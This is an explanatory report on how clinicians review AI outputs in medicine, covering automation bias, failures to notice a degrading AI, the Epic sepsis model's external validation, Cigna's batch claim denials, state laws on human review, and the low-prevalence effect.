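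Before the main experiment, 15 volunteers worked through cases aloud, and their comments show the causal check failing. One couldn't see why the AI linked violent offenses with complying with the terms of release, and expected the opposite. Liu and colleagues suggest that people facing serious charges may restrain themselves because the consequences are so severe. Letting people change a case's details and see how the AI's prediction changed didn't improve their accuracy either, and it made them more likely to name age, race or sex as important to their decisions.

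*Warnings and Endorsements* reports an online experiment on a related skill, judging how far to correct an AI's prediction. The correction should be larger when a case is unfamiliar to the AI because it lies outside the training data. Participants who saw a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases corrected both by amounts that were too similar, and ended up 143% to 176% further from the best answer than participants who saw only one kind. So people could cope with unfamiliar cases seen alone, but had trouble telling them apart when the two kinds were mixed, as they always are in a clinic. Warnings on the unfamiliar cases cut the deviation from the best answer by 35% on average, and marking the familiar cases as well increased the reduction to 49%.

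None of these studies of unfamiliar cases relied on doctors. A radiologist looking at an electrode has far more knowledge to help them notice something unusual than a crowdworker who has never set bail. Recent studies with clinicians don't deliberately give the AI unfamiliar cases, but they test whether clinicians and AI make mistakes on different patients, which is necessary for one to correct the other. In *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* (2026), a pilot with 30 cases, more than half of the readers got each of six cases wrong and the AI did poorly on seven, with only one case in common. On one cancer, 62.9% of readers were right, while the AI put the probability of cancer at under 9%.

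So there are errors for radiologists to catch, at least in a very small sample, but they may not catch them once they have seen the AI's answer. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026) found a large overall benefit from AI help, but when the AI missed an abnormality, readers went along with it 70% of the time. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study in sixteen Kenyan primary care clinics, where a language model gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of encounters. Clinicians fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 59% of those cases, although follow-up confirmed no harm to patients.

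### When information is missing or false

Language models accept almost any text as input, so they usually answer even when a patient's history contains gaps or falsehoods. Sivanathan and colleagues use the term *reasoning from silence* for the ability to draw inferences from what a patient has not said. It includes recognizing that a symptom may be missing from the conversation only because nobody asked about it.

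In one example, a 41-year-old woman tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it reached its worst within seconds, as she lifted a suitcase. That detail would point to a subarachnoid hemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain and can kill. The chatbot interprets what she typed correctly but doesn't ask how the headache began. It suggests a tension headache or migraine, says that she doesn't need a lumbar puncture, which could help find the bleeding, and sends her to routine follow-up. A doctor with so little information should consider more diagnoses, order tests more readily and ask more questions.

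The paper bases its argument on other people's experiments. The experiment closest to its claim, which Auger and Scott posted in 2026, used 1,000 simulated headache consultations. The AI models were 97.5% accurate with complete histories. When the researchers cut the information to 20% of the full history, the share of cases in which a model recognized that it couldn't yet decide rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and its list of possible diagnoses did not get longer. In a 2025 study by Griot and colleagues, almost no model could flag when missing information made a question unanswerable.

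False information can do more damage than missing information. In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Omar and colleagues planted invented details in clinical prompts, such as a fictitious laboratory value, physical sign or disease. The models elaborated on these details in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the safeguards used. Zhou and colleagues released a larger test, MedMisBench, in May 2026. Average accuracy on its 10,932 items fell from 71.1% with clean questions to 38.0% when the researchers added a plausible falsehood. The models were most easily misled by falsehoods written in authoritative clinical prose. This is worrying for hospitals, because an error copied from an old discharge letter is written in the same style.

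These rates don't show how often models go wrong on ordinary records, because researchers planted the falsehoods. Doctors believe false laboratory values too, so the rates would be more useful alongside doctors' rates on the same cases. The results also go out of date quickly. Newer models have replaced the ones behind the 2025 results, and the MedMisBench result doesn't cover models released after May 2026.

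In April 2026, Marc Succi and colleagues at Mass General Brigham published tests of 21 models on 29 written cases. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, the models were generally good at the final diagnosis but much weaker at keeping a range of possible diagnoses open. Models built for reasoning did only slightly better than the others.

Sivanathan and colleagues blame the goals developers train models for, which are to continue likely text and to please users. Neither goal penalizes a missed hemorrhage more than an unnecessary scan. But developers can add at least some of the missing caution. Lange's team wrote a framework that encourages models to hedge and ask for context, which raised the rate at which one model asked a suitable clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and another's from zero to about 74%. They have tested it only on written cases.

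Asking more questions doesn't always improve an AI's answers. Sivanathan and colleagues cite one study in which prompting a model to gather more history lowered its accuracy by as much as 11.3%. In another study, of 13,917 people, AI agents that worked through a systematic interview before settling on a diagnosis did better than agents that let the user lead the conversation.

### A sepsis model in a new hospital

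The best-known case of a clinical tool failing outside its developer's tests is the first version of Epic's sepsis model. Epic built and checked the model on 405,000 patient encounters and released it in 2018, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (2021). Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues then checked it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021).

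They measured it by the *area under the curve*, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so random guessing would score 0.5. The AUC at Michigan was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026).

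Patient Safety Solutions reports that the model raised alerts for 18% of patients on the wards and missed 67% of those who had sepsis. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospitalizations, so 1,000 hospitalizations would include about 70 cases. The model would catch 23 of them, miss 47, and raise about 157 false alarms.

Different patients explain only part of the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. Epic had relied on billing codes, which the researchers thought imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so a high score could just reflect that suspicion.

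The same model's results varied widely between studies, which is better evidence that the setting mattered. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) gives AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83. Epic released the second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. In the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues, it scored between 0.82 and 0.92 and beat the first version at all four health systems.

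### What one clinician can't see

A nurse at Michigan could have noticed that most of the sepsis alarms were false, because she saw the alarms herself. The missed patients were harder to notice because no alarm went off for them. She might remember one patient who became very ill without an alert, but someone had to review tens of thousands of records to learn that the model was missing two in three patients with sepsis.

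Slow drift is even harder to recognise, because no individual patient looks unusual. In his MIT lecture *Dataset Shift*, Manolis Kellis uses diabetes to show that the meaning of labels derived automatically from medical records can change over the years. A model trained on the old meaning still applies it to new patients.

Suppose an AI's error rate rises from 5% to 7% over a year. A doctor who reviews 100 of its outputs a month and catches 60% of the errors will find about three a month at the start and about four at the end. Chance can easily move a count that small by one or two, so she has no reason to suspect anything. If the hospital pools 10,000 reviews a month with the same catch rate, the count rises from 300 to 420, and chance would normally move it by only about 17. Even a doctor who is excellent at spotting strange cases could miss the rise on her own, because she reviews too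 few cases to notice it.

A hospital may keep using a model after a study has measured its performance. The Michigan results came out in June 2021, and according to Epic, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version of the model in August 2025.

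## Why reviewers accept wrong AI advice

Clinicians can approve wrong AI advice even on ordinary cases they have the skill to judge. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling et al., 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which faulty decision-support systems raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgment by 26%. Several things can go wrong one after another during a review, though people usually blame automation bias. A remedy for one problem may not fix the next.

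### One review, step by step

A pathologist working without AI studies an image of stained tissue and estimates what percentage of the cells are tumor cells. If she uses AI, she may see an estimate such as "60%" before she has looked at the image properly. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes this as a change of role from decision-maker to AI reviewer.

Seeing the figure early matters because of *anchoring*, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. The pathologist will probably start at 60% and adjust from there, instead of building up her own estimate from the cells.

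She may also look less carefully. Adopting a wrong output without examining it is a *commission error*, and missing something because the system didn't flag it is an *omission error*. Omission errors appeared in a 2026 eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 mammography examinations with and without AI prompts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning (Sánchez, 2026), reports that on the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time, so the missing prompts affected how they searched the images as well as what they concluded.

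If the pathologist looks carefully and gets a different figure, she has to decide whether she or the AI is wrong. Rosbach and colleagues describe a trade-off that Lee and Moray identified in 1992, in which people who trust the automation more than their own judgment tend to go along with it. She may therefore doubt her own figure even when it is right.

Rosbach and colleagues measured some of this. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts worked under a time limit on half of the images. A common measure of how far advice moves someone is the weight of advice:

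**weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)**

If the pathologist first says 40%, the AI's figure is 60% and she settles on 50%, the weight she gave the AI's advice is 0.5. In a related statistical model, the AI's figure influenced the final estimate nearly as much as the expert's own earlier one. The experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong AI one at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more experience and more confidence in their unaided estimates relied on the AI less.

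Giving advice a lot of weight isn't necessarily a mistake. A weight of about 0.5 is generally rational when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, but people tend to give it only about 0.3. The AI improved the experts' performance overall. Anchoring on the AI's advice does harm when the advice is wrong, and the pathologist usually can't tell when that is.

Wrong advice can also mislead reviewers when they believe it comes from a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

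### Forty heart sounds and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether people notice when an initially reliable AI gets worse while they are using it. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced physicians.

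Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds through headphones and classified each one as normal or abnormal. They could replay a recording as often as they liked and could see a graph of it, along with the patient's age group and sex. An AI recommended a classification. The researchers told participants that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation, but edited its recommendations by hand so that it made errors at planned points.

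| Block of ten sounds | Share of AI recommendations that were right | The AI's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 false alarm |
| 2 | 60% | 3 false alarms, 1 missed abnormality |
| 3 | 50% | 3 false alarms, 2 missed abnormalities |
| 4 | 0% | 5 false alarms, 5 missed abnormalities |

In the fourth block, the graph also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

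The researchers randomly assigned half of the participants to see the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Their first answers show how well people did without the AI.

Accuracy with the AI fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Unaided accuracy did not fall significantly, so the sounds weren't getting harder. Only six participants (12.5%) reported the decline without prompting. When asked directly about changes in the system, 37.5% said they had noticed it becoming less reliable.

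Participants also rated their confidence and their trust in the AI on five-point scales, and both fell from about 3.4 to 3.0. Among those who answered first, confidence in their unaided answers was significantly lower by the third block, although those answers were as good as before. Their trust in the AI had dropped significantly only by the fourth block. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to question themselves instead of the AI.

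That self-doubt was reasonable given what participants believed. Suppose someone is right about 75% of the sounds, believes that the AI is right about 96%, and assumes that the two make their mistakes independently. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Only the person is right 3% of the time (0.75 × 0.04), and only the AI is right 24% of the time (0.25 × 0.96). The AI is therefore eight times as likely to be right when they disagree, so the person should defer. The mistake is in the accuracy figure, which no longer applied. A hospital that quotes a vendor's old validation result to its doctors exposes them to the same mistake.

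Every participant in the experiment saw the blocks in the same order, so the order may have affected the results. Participants did a single step of a diagnosis in a laboratory, without a patient to examine or vital signs, which might have helped a doctor overrule the AI. The AI went from nearly always right to always wrong within 40 cases. Real malfunctions may be subtler or come and go, and doctors are often tired and short of time, so a failing AI could be harder to notice in a clinic. The last block combined useless recommendations with mismatched graphs, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

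### Why the pair can land between the person and the AI

In the first block, participants with the AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than people without it. Both results follow from simple arithmetic.

Let h be the person's accuracy on a yes-or-no question and a the AI's. Suppose that whenever they disagree, the person switches to the AI's answer with probability k, regardless of who is right. Then:

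**accuracy after review = h + k(a − h)**

Switching to the AI's answer matters only when the reviewer and the AI disagree. It gains a correct answer if the AI is right and loses one if the reviewer is right. If the reviewer always switches, the net gain, as a share of all cases, is the AI's accuracy minus the reviewer's (a − h).

Suppose a reviewer is right 75% of the time on her own and switches to the AI's answer in 40% of disagreements. With an AI that is 90% accurate, her accuracy rises to 81%. It falls to 69% if the AI is 60% accurate, to 65% if it is 50% accurate, and to 45% if it is always wrong. A reviewer who can't tell good advice from bad can never do better than the more accurate of the AI and her own unaided judgment.

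A reviewer who accepts some wrong AI advice can still catch many of the AI's errors. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI alone would have misclassified every recording, while the participants classified 58% correctly. In a clinic where nobody knows the AI is failing, that review protects many patients, though it is less accurate than the judgment of a person working without the AI.

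A reviewer has to accept right advice much more often than wrong advice to be more accurate than both the AI and herself working alone. If she is again right 75% of the time on her own and the AI 90%, with independent mistakes, only the AI is right in 22.5% of cases and only she is right in 7.5%. If she switches to the AI's answer in 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, she gains 18 points and loses 1.5, which brings her to 91.5%. A reviewer this good improves on the AI by 1.5 points.

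Reviewers can also do worse than the AI by rejecting advice that is right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through complex written cases with their usual resources, either alone or with GPT-4, OpenAI's language model. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so access to it closed only about a ninth of the gap between the physicians' score and the model's.

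Nobody measured why this happened. Sánchez lists explanations proposed by Goh and colleagues, including poor prompting and physicians dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* similarly argues that clinicians may reject correct outputs while accepting incorrect ones that fit what they already believe. If that is what happened, urging the physicians to be more skeptical of the AI would have lowered their scores. The trial used six written cases and a model that newer ones have since overtaken, so it provides little evidence of how large the gap is today.

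### Experience, explanations and training

Hospitals often assume that a knowledgeable reviewer will catch a wrong recommendation. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Automation Bias in Mammography* with 27 radiologists of varying experience. The radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images, with help from what they believed was an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

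| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the AI when it suggested too high a category.

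The problem is smaller in practice than these numbers suggest. As Sánchez points out, the AI was fictitious, its error rate of 12 in 40 far exceeds that of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The table also has no column for radiologists working alone. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column, so part of each drop comes from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

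Other studies disagree about how much experience protects against wrong AI advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, with and without AI. False alarms from the AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63.3% to 23.3%. For very experienced readers, the share was 63.3% with or without the false alarms. The contrast is clear but rests on only 30 readings per group. Among Schlicker's participants, experience made no difference to the results.

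Large trials of breast screening are more encouraging. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group. Some radiologists may well have followed wrong prompts, but the AI was usually right, so the gains outweighed any such losses.

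Sánchez suggests that some types of AI output are harder to check than others. A radiologist can quickly check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, but checking a diagnosis written by a language model takes much the same reasoning as making the diagnosis. No trial has tested this directly, but it would explain why AI helps in screening while GPT-4 did little to help physicians with complex cases.

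An explanation of the AI's answer should make it easier to check. Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and her colleagues tested this in 2023 with hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Each clinician read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. Two of the cases came without AI, to establish a baseline (Physician's Weekly, 2023).

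In Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 points over the baseline when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, and explanations did not make up for the harm.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the AI's explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have revealed the bias. The clinicians had the explanations on screen but did not make good use of them.

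The form of an AI's explanation may affect whether reviewers accept wrong advice. HealthManagement.org's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues (2026) in which radiologists used a language model. They performed best at diagnosis when the model showed step-by-step reasoning. When it gave a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, they were more likely to follow incorrect suggestions.

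Training doctors in the weaknesses of AI is another common proposal. Qazi, Ali and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

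Physicians with the error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second group. Using the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the participants in both groups used it.

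The scores average all six cases, and only three contained errors. If the whole unadjusted gap of 11.6 points came from those three, physicians lost an average of about 23 points on each. But the trial had no group without AI, so the gap again mixes the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. The trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't prevent the problem, but it had no untrained group, as Sánchez notes, so we can't tell whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

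### Answering before the AI does

*Cognitive forcing* makes people reason independently when they might otherwise take a shortcut. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the method to medicine and aviation, where it includes checklists, diagnostic time-outs and rules requiring doctors to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. The simplest version for AI, which Schlicker and colleagues used, requires people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's.

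There are good reasons to expect this to work. The reviewer's own answer becomes the anchor, she has to examine the evidence to reach it, and she can see how often the AI disagrees with her. A reviewer who is right about 75% of the heart sounds would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten sounds and seven or eight of the last ten.

Even so, participants who answered first were no more likely to notice the failure. Three of the 24 people in each group reported it unprompted. When the researchers asked about changes, 33.3% of those who answered first had noticed a loss of reliability, compared with 41.7% of those who saw the AI's recommendation first. In the last block, those who answered first got 52% of the sounds right, which is close to chance, while the others got 65%.

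The difference is a little over one heart sound in ten, and scores varied widely within each group. By a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads, the difference is about 1.7 standard errors, which could be chance. The experiment is better evidence that forcing didn't help than that it did harm.

It may have failed because it protected only the first answer. Participants could still revise their answers, and in the last block the AI contradicted every correct answer and agreed with every incorrect one, so participants who reconsidered whenever it disagreed would have reconsidered only their correct answers.

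In another experiment, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that forcing did significantly reduce overreliance on the AI, compared with simply showing people explanations for its recommendations. People with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited disproportionately. People also tended to dislike the designs that worked. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* reports that the most effective procedures are often the most frustrating, which is a problem for a hospital that needs its staff to keep using them.

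Buçinca and colleagues compared cognitive forcing with explanations, while Schlicker and colleagues compared answering first with seeing a bare recommendation first. Overreliance is also a narrower measure than accuracy. A procedure that makes people reject more wrong advice can make them reject more right advice too, so accuracy may not improve. Schlicker's participants had been told that the AI was 96% accurate, but its performance was collapsing when they used it.

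A later trial tested giving AI-trained physicians better information about which advice to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, an accuracy rating and a traffic light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

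Unlike having the reviewer answer first, a traffic light that varies by case can help her accept right advice more often than wrong advice. She has to do this to be more accurate than both the AI and her own unaided judgment. But the researchers had planted the errors, and other models may detect planted errors more easily than errors they would have made themselves. If all three of these other models share the recommending model's blind spot, the light will be green in the cases where the physician most needs a warning.

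### When the outcomes contradict the AI

Doctors sometimes find out later what happened to a patient, which should help them notice when an AI is wrong. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*. They analyzed answers from 105 of the self-described doctors they recruited through an online survey platform. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled half as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor chose whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

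Patients recovered at the same rates whatever their label: 70% with the drug and 20% without it. But the doctors gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and only 56% of the others. Afterward they rated its effectiveness on a scale from 0 to 100, where the right answer was 50 for both groups. They rated it 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the rest.

The doctors' own choices made the labels look correct. At those treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 48% of the others, only because more of them got the drug. A doctor who kept a rough count of recoveries would see the AI's prediction come true. To find the error, she would have to compare the two groups' recovery rates separately for treated and untreated patients. That would be difficult because only about three of every 30 "highly sensitive" patients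 would be untreated.

In a second experiment the drug did nothing, and the doctors didn't notice that either. The experiments gave them no medical history, symptoms or knowledge of the disease that could have made them suspicious, so doctors with real patients might do better. But those doctors would wait much longer for each outcome, and for many patients they would never learn it.

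## What happens to review when cases multiply and errors become rare

Participants in those experiments judged a few dozen cases at most, and the researchers made the AI wrong often enough to see how people responded. Outside the laboratory, organizations usually buy AI to handle more cases with the same staff, and they hope it will rarely be wrong. Higher caseloads and rarer errors both make human review less effective.

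### Fourteen seconds a case

Suppose an AI decides 10,000 cases a day and five people review its decisions on eight-hour shifts. Together they work 144,000 seconds, so they can give each case 14.4 seconds if they never take a break, make a phone call or wait for a record to load.

A reviewer could read a short renewal request in that time, but she couldn't also look up the patient's last kidney test and ask why nobody had repeated it. If a proper check takes three minutes, five reviewers can do 800 a day, or 8% of the total. Checking all 10,000 would take 63 reviewers, and an organization that bought the AI to save labor is unlikely to hire them.

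Higher volume also makes it harder for reviewers to pause over a case. A reviewer who spends three minutes on one odd case uses the time allotted for twelve. The pause may be well worth it for that patient, but she has to make up the time by skimming other cases or staying late.

Some reviewers have worked much faster than this. Internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, showed that its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would take about 40 hours at 1.2 seconds each.

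For a system called PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), Cigna's staff listed the tests and treatments the company would accept for particular illnesses. Software flagged claims that didn't match the list, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

The savings depended on speed. Former executives said that an ordinary denial, which a nurse and then a doctor reviewed, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. Many of the tests on the list cost about that much, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Cigna estimated in a presentation that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Reviewing each of those claims in the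 usual way would have cost more than it saved.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings, that doctors did not reject claims without examining them, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, said that it identified claims the company had a right to refuse. He may be right about many of them. ProPublica did not report what share of the denials were wrong, and the doctors' signatures are no evidence of that share either, because the doctors had not examined the claims. PXDX also used a list that people wrote, which is not the same as an AI model.

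Some claims were reviewed again because patients appealed. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though his doctor had found the deficiency through this test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX denial. If that estimate was right, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood without anyone reading the file.

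Two Cigna members later sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they claimed that Cigna broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

### Laws that require a person to decide

Many states already required a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer denied it on medical grounds. A former Cigna official said the company's lawyers had approved PXDX anyway. Newer laws are therefore meant to define what the doctor has to do.

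California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision. The software must also use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only data about groups.

Arizona's *House Bill 2175* (2025), which took effect on July 1, 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity. According to the Arizona Legislature's official summary (2025), the director must exercise independent medical judgment and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

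The Arizona Medical Association's *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims* (2025) presents the Arizona law as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker. The Arizona Legislature's earlier text, which passed the House, barred insurers from using AI to deny claims that require medical judgment, but the summary of the signed act lists no provision on AI. The Arizona Senate (2025) also narrowed the duty to review by dropping claims that depend on whether a treatment is experimental. The remaining duty applies to denials from any source, including a list like Cigna's, which arguably makes it more useful than a ban on one kind of software.

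Neither state sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per doctor. In Arizona, a medical director with 14.4 seconds per case could open the file, glance at it and agree with the software. A regulator would find it hard to establish whether she had relied "solely" on the software without seeing how long she kept the file open and how often she disagreed.

### When almost every answer is right

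Giving reviewers more time would not solve the second problem, which comes from the AI getting better. The formula for errors after review shows why. In the earlier example, the AI made 500 errors in 10,000 cases. A reviewer who caught 60% of the errors (s) but wrongly changed 2% of the correct outputs (f) cut the total to 390.

Suppose a better model makes only 50 errors in 10,000 cases, a rate of 0.5%. The same reviewer catches 30 of them and misses 20. She also wrongly changes 2% of the 9,950 correct outputs, which adds 199 errors. After review there are 219 errors, more than four times as many as the AI would have made alone.

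| AI's errors in 10,000 cases | Share caught (s) | Correct outputs wrongly changed (f) | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 60% | 2% | 390 |
| 50 | 60% | 2% | 219 |
| 50 | 30% | 2% | 234 |
| 50 | 40% | 0.2% | 50 |

If a reviewer catches a share s of the AI's errors and wrongly changes a share f of its correct outputs, review reduces the total number of errors only when the AI's error rate is above f/(s + f). With s at 60% and f at 2%, that threshold is about 3.2%. If the reviewer catches only 30% of errors, it rises to 6.25%. At an AI error rate of 0.5%, even a reviewer who caught every error would have to leave at least 99.5% of the correct outputs unchanged to avoid adding errors overall.

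The formula gives all errors the same weight, so review may still be worthwhile when it increases the number of errors, provided the errors it prevents are harmful enough compared with those it adds. In the second row of the table, the reviewer prevents 30 errors and adds 199, so each prevented error would have to do, on average, more than about 6.6 times as much harm as each added one. That is hard to believe if both kinds of error leave a patient on the wrong dose.

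### Why people miss rare targets

Reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer. People searching for something miss it more often when it is seldom there, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with an imitation of airport baggage screening, in which volunteers looked for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

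One explanation is that people who keep finding nothing start to answer "nothing there" sooner. Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff suggested in 2007 that many of the misses happened because volunteers had got used to pressing one key and pressed it before they could stop themselves. When they let people correct their last answer, the effect mostly disappeared. Wolfe's group then found that the effect persisted with more difficult images, even when people could correct themselves.

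In a 2013 study, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. An earlier laboratory study by David Gur and colleagues found no significant effect when they varied the share of abnormal chest images from 28% to 2%, so the effect of rarity may depend on the setting. Readers in a laboratory know they are being studied, which may keep them alert even when abnormal images are rare.

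When targets are rare, people give up searching sooner and are also more reluctant to report a target. When Wolfe and Michael Van Wert varied how often targets appeared, this mainly changed how much evidence people wanted before saying yes, and had much less effect on their ability to tell a target from clutter. A reviewer who has seen a thousand good outputs in a row may therefore catch fewer errors but also wrongly change fewer correct outputs, so keeping f at 2% in the table is probably too pessimistic. The last row shows what could happen if both rates fell, with s at 40% and f at 0.2%. The reviewer would prevent 20 errors a day and add 20, leaving the total unchanged.

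These experiments used images, and a wrong prescription renewal has no visual feature to look for. But they give a reason to doubt that reviewers would do as well in practice as they do in studies of AI advice. In several of those studies, the AI was wrong in a quarter to a half of the cases. People who see errors that often have more reason to keep looking than people who see one in every 200 cases.

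### Warnings that clinicians dismiss

A hospital could try having software mark the doubtful cases for its reviewers. Hospitals' electronic prescribing systems have long given doctors similar warnings about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency to pay less attention to such warnings as they accumulate. In 2006 Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed studies of drug safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them.

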